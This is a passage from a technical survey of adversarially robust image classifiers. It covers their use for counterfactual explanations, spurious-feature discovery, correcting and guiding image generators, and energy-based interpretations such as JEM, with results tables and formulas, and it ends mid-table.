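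PGD can't use this norm directly because there is no efficient way to pull an image back inside an ℓ1.5 budget. Boreiko and colleagues used a Frank–Wolfe method instead. At each step, it finds the best image in the permitted set according to the current gradient, then moves part of the way towards that image. A blend of two permitted images is also permitted, so the method never has to pull an image back.

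The main classifier was the robust ResNet-50 with a training budget of 3, briefly fine-tuned to withstand ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks as well. The synthesis budgets were 400 for ℓ1, 50 for ℓ1.5 and 12 for ℓ2. The ℓ2 budget is equivalent to about 8 grey levels per value, compared with 26 for generating whole ImageNet pictures. In one edit, from a Samoyed to a Pomeranian (both fluffy dogs), the changes were an average of 78 pixels from the dog with ℓ2 and 3 pixels with ℓ1.5.

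| | ℓ1 | ℓ1.5 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Judged to add meaningful features of the class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Judged subtle yet understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |
| FID | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged edits towards 94 targets. The ℓ1 edits did badly because they gave single pixels extreme colours. The ℓ1.5 edits beat the ℓ2 edits on realism and subtlety by a statistically significant margin, though the researchers still called most of the ℓ1.5 edits unrealistic. The small lead of ℓ1.5 in FID, where lower is better, depends on the fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the same classifier scored 16.4 with ℓ1.5 and 15.6 with ℓ2.

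### Borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

All of these methods explain only robust classifiers, and few people would deploy one that labels 57.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly when standard networks exceed 85%. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) presents a method meant to explain standard classifiers. The method adds noise to a photograph, up to the halfway point of a diffusion model's 200 stages, and the model then removes it. The noise preserves the coarse layout but lets the details change. At each stage of the removal, the method nudges the picture towards both the target class and the original. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, so the guidance towards the target class has to come from a classifier.

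Nudging with the gradient of Swin, an accurate standard network, hardly changed the picture. Their solution brings in a second, robust classifier. Let v be the gradient of the target classifier (the one to be explained) and w the gradient of the robust one. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the method follows w. Otherwise it follows

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\, \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} + \sin 30^\circ\, \frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert}$$

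where $w_\perp$ is the part of w at right angles to v. The result is the direction closest to the robust gradient that stays within 30° of the target classifier's own. A small step along u still raises the target classifier's log-probability, at 87% of the fastest possible rate. Augustin and colleagues tried angles from 1° to 50°. At 15° or less, features of the class often failed to appear, and from 30° they appeared in every example.

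They compared their diffusion edits with the ℓ1.5 edits, using a robust classifier for both. The diffusion edits had a better FID, 17.6 against 25.6, and 20 people found meaningful features in 62% of them, compared with 48% of the ℓ1.5 edits. The diffusion edits were also larger, with an average ℓ2 change of 48, compared with 26 for the ℓ1.5 edits. A change of 48 is about as large as Santurkar and colleagues allowed when using PGD to generate pictures from scratch, so the diffusion edits are small only in the sense that they keep the picture's layout. The comparison doesn't test the 30° correction, because a robust classifier doesn't need it. For standard classifiers, the paper's evidence is example pictures.

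### Flaws that the edits exposed

Counterfactuals can also reveal spurious features, such as the blue sky that one classifier associated with horses.

When Boreiko and colleagues edited photographs towards the class "Granny Smith", a green apple, letters kept appearing in the images. They found watermarks on 90 of the roughly 1,300 training photographs for the class, 53 of them from one picture agency, iStockphoto. To test whether the iStockphoto watermark influenced the classifier, they stamped an imitation of it on the test photographs and measured precision, the share of images the classifier labelled "Granny Smith" that show one.

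| Classifier | Precision before | Precision after | Overall accuracy before | Overall accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 43.8% | 57.5% | 50.4% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% | 76.0% | 62.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 90.3% | 68.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

The last two are standard networks. The robust classifier had helped the researchers find a flaw in the shared training data, and the other networks had learned the same flaw.

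Other findings rest on weaker checks. Editing a photograph of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" produced a shark, but editing it towards "white shark" produced a grid, apparently the bars of the cages that protect underwater photographers. Edits towards "tench", a fish that anglers like to pose with, added fingers and faces. In both cases the training photographs contain many such objects, but Boreiko and colleagues report no test like the one for the watermark. Augustin and colleagues, using diffusion edits, found that edits towards "bee" added flowers but no bee. Edits towards "tiger cat" added the face of a tiger, which led them to discover real tigers among the training photographs for that class. They saw no letters in the Granny Smith edits for Swin and ConvNeXt, another standard network. Both networks had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which may have helped, but the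 watermark affected EfficientNet-B7 even though it had trained on a far larger collection still.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, turned these chance discoveries into a search of all 1,000 classes. For the training photographs of one class, they found which of the representation's 2,048 contributions to the class score rise and fall together, and used these patterns to rewrite the score:

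$$S_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Each $\alpha_l$ is the share due to one pattern. For "hummingbird", one pattern corresponds to bird feeders, which are fully visible in 15% of the training photographs. A variant of PGD was then used to raise a single $\alpha_l$ on a robust classifier, starting from a plain grey image and running for 200 steps with an ℓ2 budget of 30. The grey image contains no feeder, so any feeder that appears comes from the classifier's gradient. If the classifier also labels the result "hummingbird" with high confidence, the feeder alone may be enough to trigger the class.

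A researcher looked at ten such images per class, together with training photographs and heat maps. This took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the list, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained, including graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus for "koala" and jets of water for "fireboat".

To check this, Neuhaus and colleagues searched 9 million real photographs for ones that contain the feature but not the object. They found many that the robust classifier and three standard ones all misclassified. All four labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. Real photographs are stronger evidence than synthetic pictures, but these do not show how common the error is, because the researchers selected photographs that the networks got wrong.

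They built a test set from such photographs, with 75 pictures for each of 100 features. The score is the chance that a classifier gives a higher class probability to a genuine photograph of the class than to a picture with only the feature. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.80, or 0.91 after training on a larger ImageNet in which feeders and eucalyptus are separate classes. The robust network's low score is partly due to how the photographs were selected, because its own $\alpha_l$ values were used to rank the candidates. But a second robust ResNet-50 that was not used in the selection scored only 0.65. This fits the analysis by Moayeri and colleagues, in which ℓ2 adversarial training increased reliance on spurious features, though low accuracy may also contribute to the low scores.

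Finally, Neuhaus and colleagues removed the positive part of each spurious $\alpha_l$ from the class score, without retraining. The robust network's score rose from 0.63 to 0.76, and its accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Transferring the same repair to ConvNeXt-L raised that network's score by less than 0.02.

### Measuring distance with robust features

Another way to use a robust network is to let it judge how much a picture has changed. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use one to explain standard classifiers that separate two classes, such as cats and dogs. (A geodesic is a shortest path on a curved surface.) Their pictures come from StyleGAN, a GAN whose generator g turns a list of numbers, the code z, into an image. To edit a cat into a dog, they find the code of the cat photograph and the code of some real dog photograph,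 place a chain of codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$ between them, and minimise

$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k w_k \left\lVert h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i)) \right\rVert_2^2$$

where $h_k$ is the response of layer k in a robust ResNet-50 and $w_k$ adjusts for the layer's size. The squares make one big jump cost more than many small steps, so the cat changes into the dog gradually. After 200 steps with both ends fixed, the dog end becomes free to move for another 300, and the loss of the classifier under study joins the objective with a growing weight. At intervals, the method cuts the chain at the point nearest the cat that the classifier already labels "dog". The final end point is the counterfactual.

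On photographs of animal faces, the edits had an FID of 8.3, while the best of four earlier methods that search StyleGAN codes had 12.7. Their LPIPS score, where lower means closer to the original, was 0.24, against 0.59. The classifier assigned 95% of the edits to the target class, about the same as for the other methods. Zaher and colleagues also used the features of a second robust network to measure how much nearer an edit lies to training photographs of the target class than to those of other classes. The average margin was 0.74, against 0.05 for the best of the other methods. That measure may favour a method built on robust features, but the edits also scored better on FID and LPIPS, which use standard networks.

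The paper's explanation for the success, that the robust distance heavily penalizes adversarial patterns, is doubtful. By the formula, a change that barely alters the features $h_k$ adds almost nothing to the distance, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore adversarial patterns. More plausibly, the robust distance helps by registering visible changes that a standard distance can miss. Engstrom and colleagues had shown that two pictures can look entirely different and still have nearly the same standard features. Invisible patterns may be absent because the search starts from a real dog, while the four rival methods start from the cat. The main comparison changes the distance and the starting point together, so it can't separate their effects.

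### Whose features the picture shows

When PGD edits a photograph using only a robust classifier, the new features come from that classifier, and the choice of norm affects which ones appear. A diffusion edit of a standard classifier involves the target classifier, a robust helper and the diffusion model, and any of the three could have supplied the flower in the "bee" picture. The diffusion model's training images included many bees on flowers, even though they had no labels. Augustin and colleagues tried three robust networks as the helper and found that changing the helper altered the edits about as little as changing the random seed. This could mean that the target classifier determines the picture, or that the three helpers affect the edits in similar ways.

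Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran a more telling test by replacing the target classifier with a network with random weights, which contained no information about any class. They also ran the method on real classifiers with and without the robust helper. They then used other classifiers to check whether the edits showed the target class. The table gives the share of edits that each of these classifiers assigned to the target class, for six pairs of related classes such as cheetah and leopard, with 50 photographs per pair.

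| Judge | ConvNeXt with robust helper | ConvNeXt alone | Random network with robust helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (the helper itself) | 28% | 1% | 21% |
| AlexNet | 36% | 6% | 23% |
| U-Net classifier | 40% | 5% | 22% |
| Swin | 54% | 20% | 14% |

The judges classified about a fifth of the random network's edits as the target class, although that network should have produced no leopards. Without the robust classifier as a helper, that share fell to between 0% and 4%, so the leopards came from the robust classifier and not from the diffusion model. ConvNeXt does contribute, since all four judges classified more edits as the target class with it than with the random network, though the size of the contribution depends on the judge. Swin's figures suggest a large contribution, but Swin and ConvNeXt are both accurate standard networks and may respond to the same invisible patterns.

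Väth and colleagues propose discarding every edit that the target classifier does not itself assign to the target class. This rule would remove all of the random network's edits, but it could keep edits whose visible changes did not cause the decision. When used alone, ConvNeXt assigned 83% of its own edits to the target class, even though the other judges rarely did. An edit made with the helper can therefore contain both an invisible pattern that changes ConvNeXt's decision and visible spots that the robust classifier added. A person looking at the picture would credit the decision to the spots. Checking whether the spots affect the decision requires testing them separately, as Boreiko and colleagues did with the watermark and Neuhaus and colleagues did with photographs of empty bird feeders.

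The same problem affects how researchers score these methods. If a classifier relies on the wrong features, a faithful edit should look wrong, so Väth and colleagues warn against counting low agreement among the judges as a failure of the method. Measures of realism, however, give higher scores to edits that look right. If a classifier recognised dogs only by their collars, a faithful edit of a cat would add a collar and change nothing else. The method of Zaher and colleagues starts from a photograph of a real dog and keeps the path smooth, so it could well return a convincing dog with a collar and score well on every measure, without revealing that the classifier had relied only on the collar.

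## Improving the output of other image generators

A robust classifier that starts from coloured noise has to create the whole picture, and its class score does little to make the result look like a photograph. Instead, a model trained to generate images can supply a nearly realistic picture, so that the classifier only has to strengthen the features of the class. Researchers have used classifiers both to correct finished images and to steer a generator while it is producing an image.

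### Correcting finished images

*BIGRoC* (Ganz and Elad, 2021) uses the first approach. It needs an image from any generator, a class label and a robust classifier trained on the same kind of pictures. Starting from the generated image, it takes seven targeted PGD steps towards the label, each of size 1.5ε/7, where ε is the synthesis budget. It does not use the generator's weights, so it also works on a picture of unknown origin.

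If a generator takes a class as input, the method uses that class as the label. Otherwise it uses the class that the classifier scores highest, which can leave the classes unbalanced. Among 100 images from SNGAN, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, 36 came out as deer and only 3 as horses. Ganz and Elad therefore add a constant to each class score before choosing the label, so that the average score over a set of generated images is the same for every class. With this correction, PGD turned many of the deer into horses, giving 9 deer and 15 horses. They say that the imbalance hurts only the automatic scores and that the method makes the pictures look better even without the correction.

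The budget depends on how much repair a generator's images need. The table converts the budgets to grey levels per value, assuming the change is spread evenly.

| Generator | Images | Budget (grey levels) | FID before | FID after | IS before | IS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | CIFAR-10 | 58 | 152.0 | 88.7 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| WGAN-GP | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| BigGAN | CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 7.45 | 6.79 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
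| SNGAN | ImageNet, 128 × 128 | 23 | 62.3 | 40.4 | 13.1 | 71.7 |
| BigGAN-deep | ImageNet, 128 × 128 | 5.8 | 6.02 | 5.71 | 145.8 | 226.2 |
| Guided diffusion | ImageNet, 128 × 128 | 1.7 | 2.97 | 2.53 | 141.4 | 169.7 |
| Guided diffusion | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 0.9 | 3.94 | 3.63 | 215.8 | 260.0 |

A VAE (variational autoencoder) is an older type of generator whose images tend to be blurry. For SNGAN on ImageNet, the budget is nearly as large as the one Santurkar and colleagues used to generate ImageNet pictures from scratch. For the diffusion model, it is 1.5, half the classifier's training budget of 3. That search stays within the distance that adversarial training covers and starts from something close to a photograph, so the classifier works under nearly the conditions it was trained for.

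FID improves by 14.8% and 7.9% in the last two rows. The first figure is uncertain because the paper's appendix lists an FID of 2.75 instead of 2.53 for what appears to be the same experiment. If 2.75 is correct, the gain is halved.

Ganz and Elad also repeated the procedure with other classifiers, a control missing from the 2019 work on synthesis. On the 128 × 128 diffusion images, a standard ResNet-50 worsened FID from 2.97 to 3.19, while a classifier trained on noisy images, but not adversarially, improved it to 2.77. On WGAN-GP's weaker images, the standard classifier improved FID from 22.3 to 19.7, and robust classifiers with training budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 reached 18.8, 16.3 and 15.9. Robust training therefore matters, but the standard classifier achieved more than a third of the best improvement on WGAN-GP's images.

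Evaluators saw 100 diffusion images beside the corrected versions and judged which looked better. Of 1,038 answers, 56% favoured the corrected image, 19% the original, and the rest neither. The corrected image won in 83 of the 100 pairs. The classifier concentrates its small changes on edges and textures, which makes the pictures sharper and raises their contrast. The survey did not include an ordinary sharpening filter, which might have won many of the same votes.

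Earlier methods for improving a GAN's images used the GAN's own discriminator, the network trained to detect fakes, and also needed the generator's weights. On ImageNet images from one GAN, the best of these methods raised IS from 36.8 to 40.2, while BIGRoC raised it to 44.7. On CIFAR-10 the two approaches performed equally well. *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarialy-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination* (2024) extended BIGRoC to consistency models, which are related to diffusion models but faster.

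### Steering a diffusion model

A correction applied at the end goes straight into the finished picture, flaws included. If the classifier acts during generation, the denoiser can still clean up after it. This is classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used to produce the diffusion images in the table above. For a partly denoised picture $x_t$, Bayes' rule gives the same sum as in restoration, with the class y in place of the measurements:

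$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t|y) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y|x_t)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term and a classifier the second. At each stage the diffusion model proposes an average next picture μ and a variance Σ for the random noise around it. Guidance shifts the average to

$$\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y|x_t)$$

and then draws the next picture as usual. The classifier must cope with every level of noise, so it trains on noisy photographs and receives the noise level as a second input.

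Under Bayes' rule, the scale s should be 1, but this did not work with a diffusion model trained without labels. The classifier gave the final images a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but they did not look like that class, and FID rose from 26.2 without guidance to 33.0. A scale of 10 produced recognisable classes and an FID of 12.0. A large scale favours images that the classifier assigns to the intended class with high confidence, but it reduces variety. Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results by guiding a diffusion model that already received the label, where a scale of 1 lowered FID from 10.9 to 4.6.

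### Guidance from a robust classifier

A classifier that gives a moderate probability to a class the picture doesn't resemble is probably responding to patterns people can't see. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) argue that ordinary training doesn't constrain the direction of the classifier's gradient. They adapt a proof from earlier work, which shows that adding the same arbitrary function g(x) to every class score changes the gradients of the scores by ∇g but leaves the loss and the predicted labels unchanged.

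The proof is correct, but it does not apply to guidance. Guidance follows the gradient of the log-probability, which depends only on the differences between class scores, so g cancels out. It also cancels out of the loss gradient that PGD uses, so adversarial training would not remove g either. A weaker argument still holds. Ordinary training rewards the right probabilities at the training images but does little to directly limit how steeply they change nearby. In standard classifiers, they change steeply in directions that mean nothing to people, and adversarial training penalises that steepness.

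An off-the-shelf robust classifier would fail on heavily noised pictures, so Kawar and colleagues trained a new one on ImageNet at 128 × 128. For each photograph, they did the following:

1. Pick a random stage of the diffusion process and add the matching amount of noise.
2. Attack the noisy picture with up to seven PGD steps, within an ℓ2 training budget of 0.5.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gets the label wrong.
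4. Update the weights to raise the probability of the true label on the attacked picture.

The third step keeps the task learnable. Early in training, the classifier mislabels most noisy pictures even without an attack, so it trains on them without one. The attacks get longer as the classifier improves.

They then guided the label-aware diffusion model with each classifier separately, using that classifier's best scale. In the table, precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones in a network's feature space, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones.

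| ImageNet, 128 × 128 | No guidance | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Nearly all of the improvement in FID comes from guidance itself. Robust training improves FID by a further 0.12, and by only 0.04 on CIFAR-10 (7.58 against 7.62). Recall is lower with the robust classifier because it was used with a larger guidance scale. At equal scales, its recall is the same or slightly higher.

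Evaluators modestly preferred images made with the robust classifier to those made with the standard one. They saw 200 pairs of images, each made from the same noise and label, and chose the one that was more realistic and closer to the label. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the standard one. Where the standard classifier did better, its images mostly had better lighting, colour or focus.

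*GradCheck* (2024) found a far larger effect. Guiding with a robust classifier instead of a non-robust one lowered FID by about 100 points and raised the share of images that the guiding classifier assigned to the intended class by over 80 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to the non-robust classifier's unstable gradient, which pointed in different directions from one stage to the next, so its nudges did not accumulate. Kawar and colleagues probably saw a smaller gap because their diffusion model was already given the class and their standard classifier had trained on noisy images, which by itself makes gradients somewhat more meaningful.

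### Correcting a flow

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses an adversarially trained classifier to correct flow matching models. These models turn noise into a picture by following a learned direction of movement, without adding fresh noise on the way. Small errors in the learned movement cause errors in the pictures. But one can run the same flow backwards from real photographs and record the states it passes through. Running it forwards from those states should lead back to the photographs.

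The classifier learns to tell these backward states from the ones that the flow reaches when it starts from random noise. Its classes are "leads to a photograph" and "comes from noise", although the paper also shows a version that includes object classes. During generation, the classifier's gradient pushes each state towards the backward kind. Training adds PGD attacks on both kinds of state, and a second term that makes the gradient near a backward state point back towards it.

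The paper compares this classifier with a score model, a network trained without attacks to estimate the direction in which backward states become more probable. The table gives results on CIFAR-10. Evaluations are network runs per picture, and each classifier correction counts as two.

| Method | Evaluations | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Flow alone | 40 | 4.34 |
| Flow alone | 52 | 3.59 |
| Flow alone | 60 | 3.47 |
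| One classifier correction | 42 | 3.57 |
| Five classifier corrections | 50 | 3.47 |
| One score-model correction | 41 | 3.45 |
| Eleven score-model corrections | 51 | 3.37 |

The classifier saved some computation, since the flow alone needed 60 evaluations to match the best result with the classifier. With a second flow model, that advantage disappeared. Five classifier corrections gave 3.62 after 50 evaluations, and the flow alone reached 3.60 after 52. The score model did better than the classifier in both cases and was the only one of the two used in the paper's ImageNet experiment.

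A plot shows that without adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and further corrections helped only inconsistently. A classifier used this way therefore seems to need adversarial training, although the task can be done without a classifier.

### Guidance without a classifier

Diffusion research had already moved in that direction. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one denoiser that receives the class label most of the time and a blank the rest of the time. At each stage of generation they run it both ways and exaggerate the difference:

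$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

Here ε(·) is the noise the denoiser predicts, with or without the label, and w is the guidance strength. By Bayes' rule, $p(y|x_t)$ is proportional to $p(x_t|y)/p(x_t)$, so the difference between the two predictions takes the place of a classifier's gradient. With w = 0.3, FID on ImageNet at 128 × 128 was 2.43, better than with guidance by either the standard or the robust classifier. This took 256 stages, each with two runs of the denoiser. With half as many stages, FID was 3.04.

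Classifier-free guidance became the usual method. It requires a one-line change to training and no second network. Kawar and colleagues defend the older approach, classifier guidance, as more flexible because a new classifier can add classes without retraining the generator, and sampling can follow the gradients of several classes at once.

Ho and Salimans also had another reason to drop the classifier. Following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, so they asked whether guidance improved FID and IS only by fooling the classifier used to compute them. Their own method improves both scores without such a gradient. This shows that guidance can improve the scores without fooling that classifier, though classifier guidance may still sometimes fool it. At w = 4, their method reached an IS of 421, well above the 331.9 that Santurkar and colleagues list for training photographs,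 but the FID was 21.5 and the images had oversaturated colours. Exaggerating a class is therefore enough to produce a very high IS and a poor FID, even without any pattern aimed at a classifier.

### Scoring one classifier's corrections with another

IS has the same weakness for corrected pictures as for pictures generated by a classifier, because Inception and the robust ImageNet classifiers were trained on the same classes. BIGRoC, for example, raised BigGAN-deep's IS by 55% but improved its FID by only 5%.

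FID is harder to improve artificially, but it can still mislead. *What FID Hides* (2026) started from noise and adjusted the pixels of 512 small images until their Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of ImageNet photographs. The images reached an FID of 24.7 but remained unrecognisable. Two sets of real photographs scored 58.6 in the same test, which is high because small samples raise FID. This is an extreme case because the search used Inception itself, while BIGRoC and robust guidance do not. Following a classifier's gradient also does not automatically improve FID, since the standard classifier made it worse for the diffusion images.

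A lower FID after correction therefore shows only that the images' Inception statistics have moved closer to those of photographs; the pictures may not look more real. When Yang and colleagues trained generators on Fréchet distances computed with different networks, the generator with the best FID often did not produce the best-looking images. *AdvFD* (2026) calls this overfitting "Fréchet hacking" and checks its own gains with feature networks that were not used in training. The same check would be useful for robust correctors, ideally with a network that was never trained on ImageNet labels, but neither Ganz and Elad nor Kawar and colleagues report one. Their human surveys are better evidence that the pictures improved, and show a clear preference for BIGRoC's sharpened images and a slight one for robust guidance.

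## The classifier as an energy function, and training it to generate

When a robust classifier corrects a finished picture or steers a diffusion model, another network supplies most of what makes the result look like a photograph. In the formulas for restoration and guidance, that network's contribution was log p(x), which measures how probable a picture is regardless of its class. An ordinary classifier's scores also give a value for log p(x), as Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues showed in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019). They then trained a classifier so that this value would reflect how probable a picture is.

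### Two energies from one list of scores

An energy function E assigns a number to every picture, and the number stands for a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

Low energy means high probability. Z is the total of $e^{-E}$ over all possible pictures, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z for a large network, but it is the same for every picture, so it drops out of comparisons between two pictures and gradients with respect to the pixels.

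Grathwohl and colleagues define the energy of a picture together with a label as minus the class score:

$$E(x,y) = -S_y(x), \qquad p(x,y) = \frac{e^{S_y(x)}}{Z}$$

Adding up p(x, y) over all labels gives the probability of the picture alone, and with it the marginal energy:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{S_k(x)}$$

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and leaves the usual softmax, so the classifier's predictions stay exactly as they were. The classification loss turns out to be the difference between the two energies:

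$$L(x,y) = -\log p(y|x) = E(x,y) - E(x)$$

For scores of 5, 3 and 0, the joint energy of the first category is −5 and the marginal energy is −5.13. Their difference, 0.13, equals the softmax loss for that category.

A good picture of a goldfish is one that is probable among goldfish pictures, so a generator should raise p(x|y). Synthesis by PGD lowers the classification loss, which raises p(y|x). In terms of the scores, the two gradients are

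$$\nabla_x \log p(x|y) = \nabla_x S_y(x), \qquad \nabla_x \log p(y|x) = \nabla_x S_y(x) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

PGD on the loss therefore pushes each picture towards the class and away from pictures that are probable in general. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score instead, which in effect dropped the subtracted term.

### What the classification loss leaves open

Following the score is an improvement only if the score contains a sensible log p(x), and nothing in ordinary training makes sure of that. Take Barratt and Sharma's one-dimensional example, with two equally common classes whose bell curves are centred on −1 and +1. One classifier uses the true log densities as its scores (leaving out a constant), and another uses much simpler ones:

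| | Score for the "+" class | Score for the "−" class |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | −(x − 1)²/4 | −(x + 1)²/4 |
| Classifier B | x | 0 |

In both cases the difference between the scores is x, so the classifiers give the same probabilities for every x and have the same loss on every example. Gradient ascent on A's "+" score stops at x = 1, the centre of the class, but on B's "+" score it never stops, and the density implied by B's score grows without limit.

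Any classifier has the same freedom. Adding 10 to all three scores in the earlier example leaves the probabilities at 88%, 12% and 0.6% but makes the picture about 22,000 times as probable according to the energy formula. The 10 is a simple case of g(x), the arbitrary function that can be added to every class score in Kawar and colleagues' argument. Grathwohl and colleagues use this freedom to store log p(x).

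Adversarial training doesn't determine g(x) either. If a robust classifier's scores do contain information about p(x), that information comes from the architecture and the course of training, because the loss doesn't require it.

### Training the marginal energy

Grathwohl and colleagues filled the gap by training on log p(y|x) + log p(x), which equals log p(x, y). They called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. The first part is the ordinary classification loss. For the second, the gradient with respect to the weights is

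$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = -\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(\hat{x})\right]$$

Each update lowers the energy of real photographs and raises the energy of pictures $\hat{x}$ that the model itself makes probable. These negative samples come from Langevin dynamics, a search that steps down the energy gradient and adds random noise each time:

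$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_x E_\theta(x_t) + \text{noise}$$

If the current model gives low energy to some kind of static, the search will find it, and the update will raise its energy.

On CIFAR-10, JEM labelled 92.9% of photographs correctly and generated pictures with an FID of 38.4. A comparable standard classifier reached 95.8%. Most of that gap arose because Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation, which alone raised the error from 4.2% to 6.4%. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using the statistics of the current batch. When they trained p(x|y) directly, as some earlier energy models had done, accuracy fell to 30.1% and FID worsened to 61.8.

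JEM's probabilities were also more trustworthy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, while the same architecture with ordinary training was badly overconfident. But JEM's training was unstable, and for years JEM and its direct successors were limited to images of 32 × 32 pixels.

### Low energy around real photographs

Robust classifiers can generate recognisable images without any training on log p(x), and several groups have used the energy formulas to explain why. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) tracked the joint energy E(x, y) of photographs and their true labels during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, over 50 passes through the data. Each attack raised a photograph's joint energy, and the weight update then lowered it again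 for the attacked image. Repeating this should leave each photograph in the middle of a low, flat region of the energy.

By contrast, the updates raised the marginal energy about as often as they lowered it, with changes scattered around zero, as one would expect since the loss doesn't determine it.

They also mapped the joint energy around one CIFAR-10 photograph in two random directions. For a standard classifier, the photograph had high energy and the surface around it was steep. For a robust classifier, the surface was lower and smoother, although its lowest point was still to one side of the photograph. This is suggestive, but the map covers only one image and two of the 3,072 independent directions in which it can change.

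The theory predicts that if what matters is finding high-energy neighbours of a photograph and lowering their energy, random noise should work too, but less efficiently, because a random direction is rarely damaging. Zhu and colleagues trained otherwise standard classifiers on photographs with three strengths of added noise. Accuracy was almost the same for all three. With the weakest noise, gradient steps produced shapes that were hard to recognise. Medium noise gave a visible outline of a ship, and the strongest gave recognisable ships, cars and birds.

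That result is good evidence that attacks themselves aren't essential. But it doesn't favor the energy theory, because Tsipras and colleagues' explanation also predicts it. On their account, a network that has learned to ignore strong noise must also rely on features large enough for people to see. Synthesis seeds are another problem for the energy theory, because they start far outside the flattened region. Flatness could explain why a nearly finished picture stays coherent, but it explains little of how the search gets that far.

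Zhu and colleagues then changed the training to match the theory. Their first version replaced the loss with E(x, y) alone, in both the attack and the later synthesis. The full version, JEAT, also trained log p(x) with Langevin samples, as JEM does.

| CIFAR-10 | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 7.50 | 60.90 |
| Attack and synthesis on the joint energy | 7.91 | 56.85 |
| JEM | 8.66 | 38.40 |
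| JEAT | 8.80 | 38.24 |

Switching to the joint energy improves FID by 4 points, and training log p(x) as well improves it by almost 19 more. JEM gets practically the same FID without adversarial training, so most of the improvement in image quality came from explicitly training p(x). Adversarial training added robustness. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 8 grey levels, JEAT kept 30.6% accuracy and JEM 6.1%, although JEAT was less accurate on unaltered photographs (85.2% against 92.9%).

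### Attacked photographs as negative samples

JEM needs negative samples, pictures that the model wrongly makes probable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial examples do this job. Training on log p(x, y) raises the score of a real photograph x with its label y and lowers the score of a generated picture $\hat{x}$ with the label $\hat{y}$ that the model gives it. Adding and subtracting the score of $\hat{x}$ with the label y splits the comparison into two parts:

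$$S_y(x) - S_{\hat{y}}(\hat{x}) = \underbrace{S_y(x) - S_y(\hat{x})}_{\text{same label, two pictures}} + \underbrace{S_y(\hat{x}) - S_{\hat{y}}(\hat{x})}_{\text{same picture, two labels}}$$

The gradient of the "same picture" part, averaged over the labels the model might give, is the gradient of $\log p(y|\hat{x})$. If $\hat{x}$ is an attacked photograph, this gradient gives the weight update of adversarial training. The attack also resembles Langevin sampling, because it raises the loss E(x, y) − E(x) partly by lowering the marginal energy E(x). Ordinary training fits the same scheme but uses real photographs as the negative samples, so it corrects the energy only at those photographs.

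The equation also shows where the analogy stops, because adversarial training leaves out the "same label" part, the only part that compares one picture's energy with another's. Without it, g(x) can still be anything. Wang and colleagues point out that a variant called TRADES compensates for the omission by penalising differences between the probabilities for a photograph and for its attacked copy. But equal probabilities don't require equal scores, so TRADES doesn't determine g(x) either.

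According to their theory, lowering the classification loss also lowers p(x), and a search should do better without that side effect. They tested three search rules on the CIFAR-10 classifier that Santurkar and colleagues had released.

| Gradient followed | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Class score minus log p(x) (the classification loss) | 9.26 | 56.72 |
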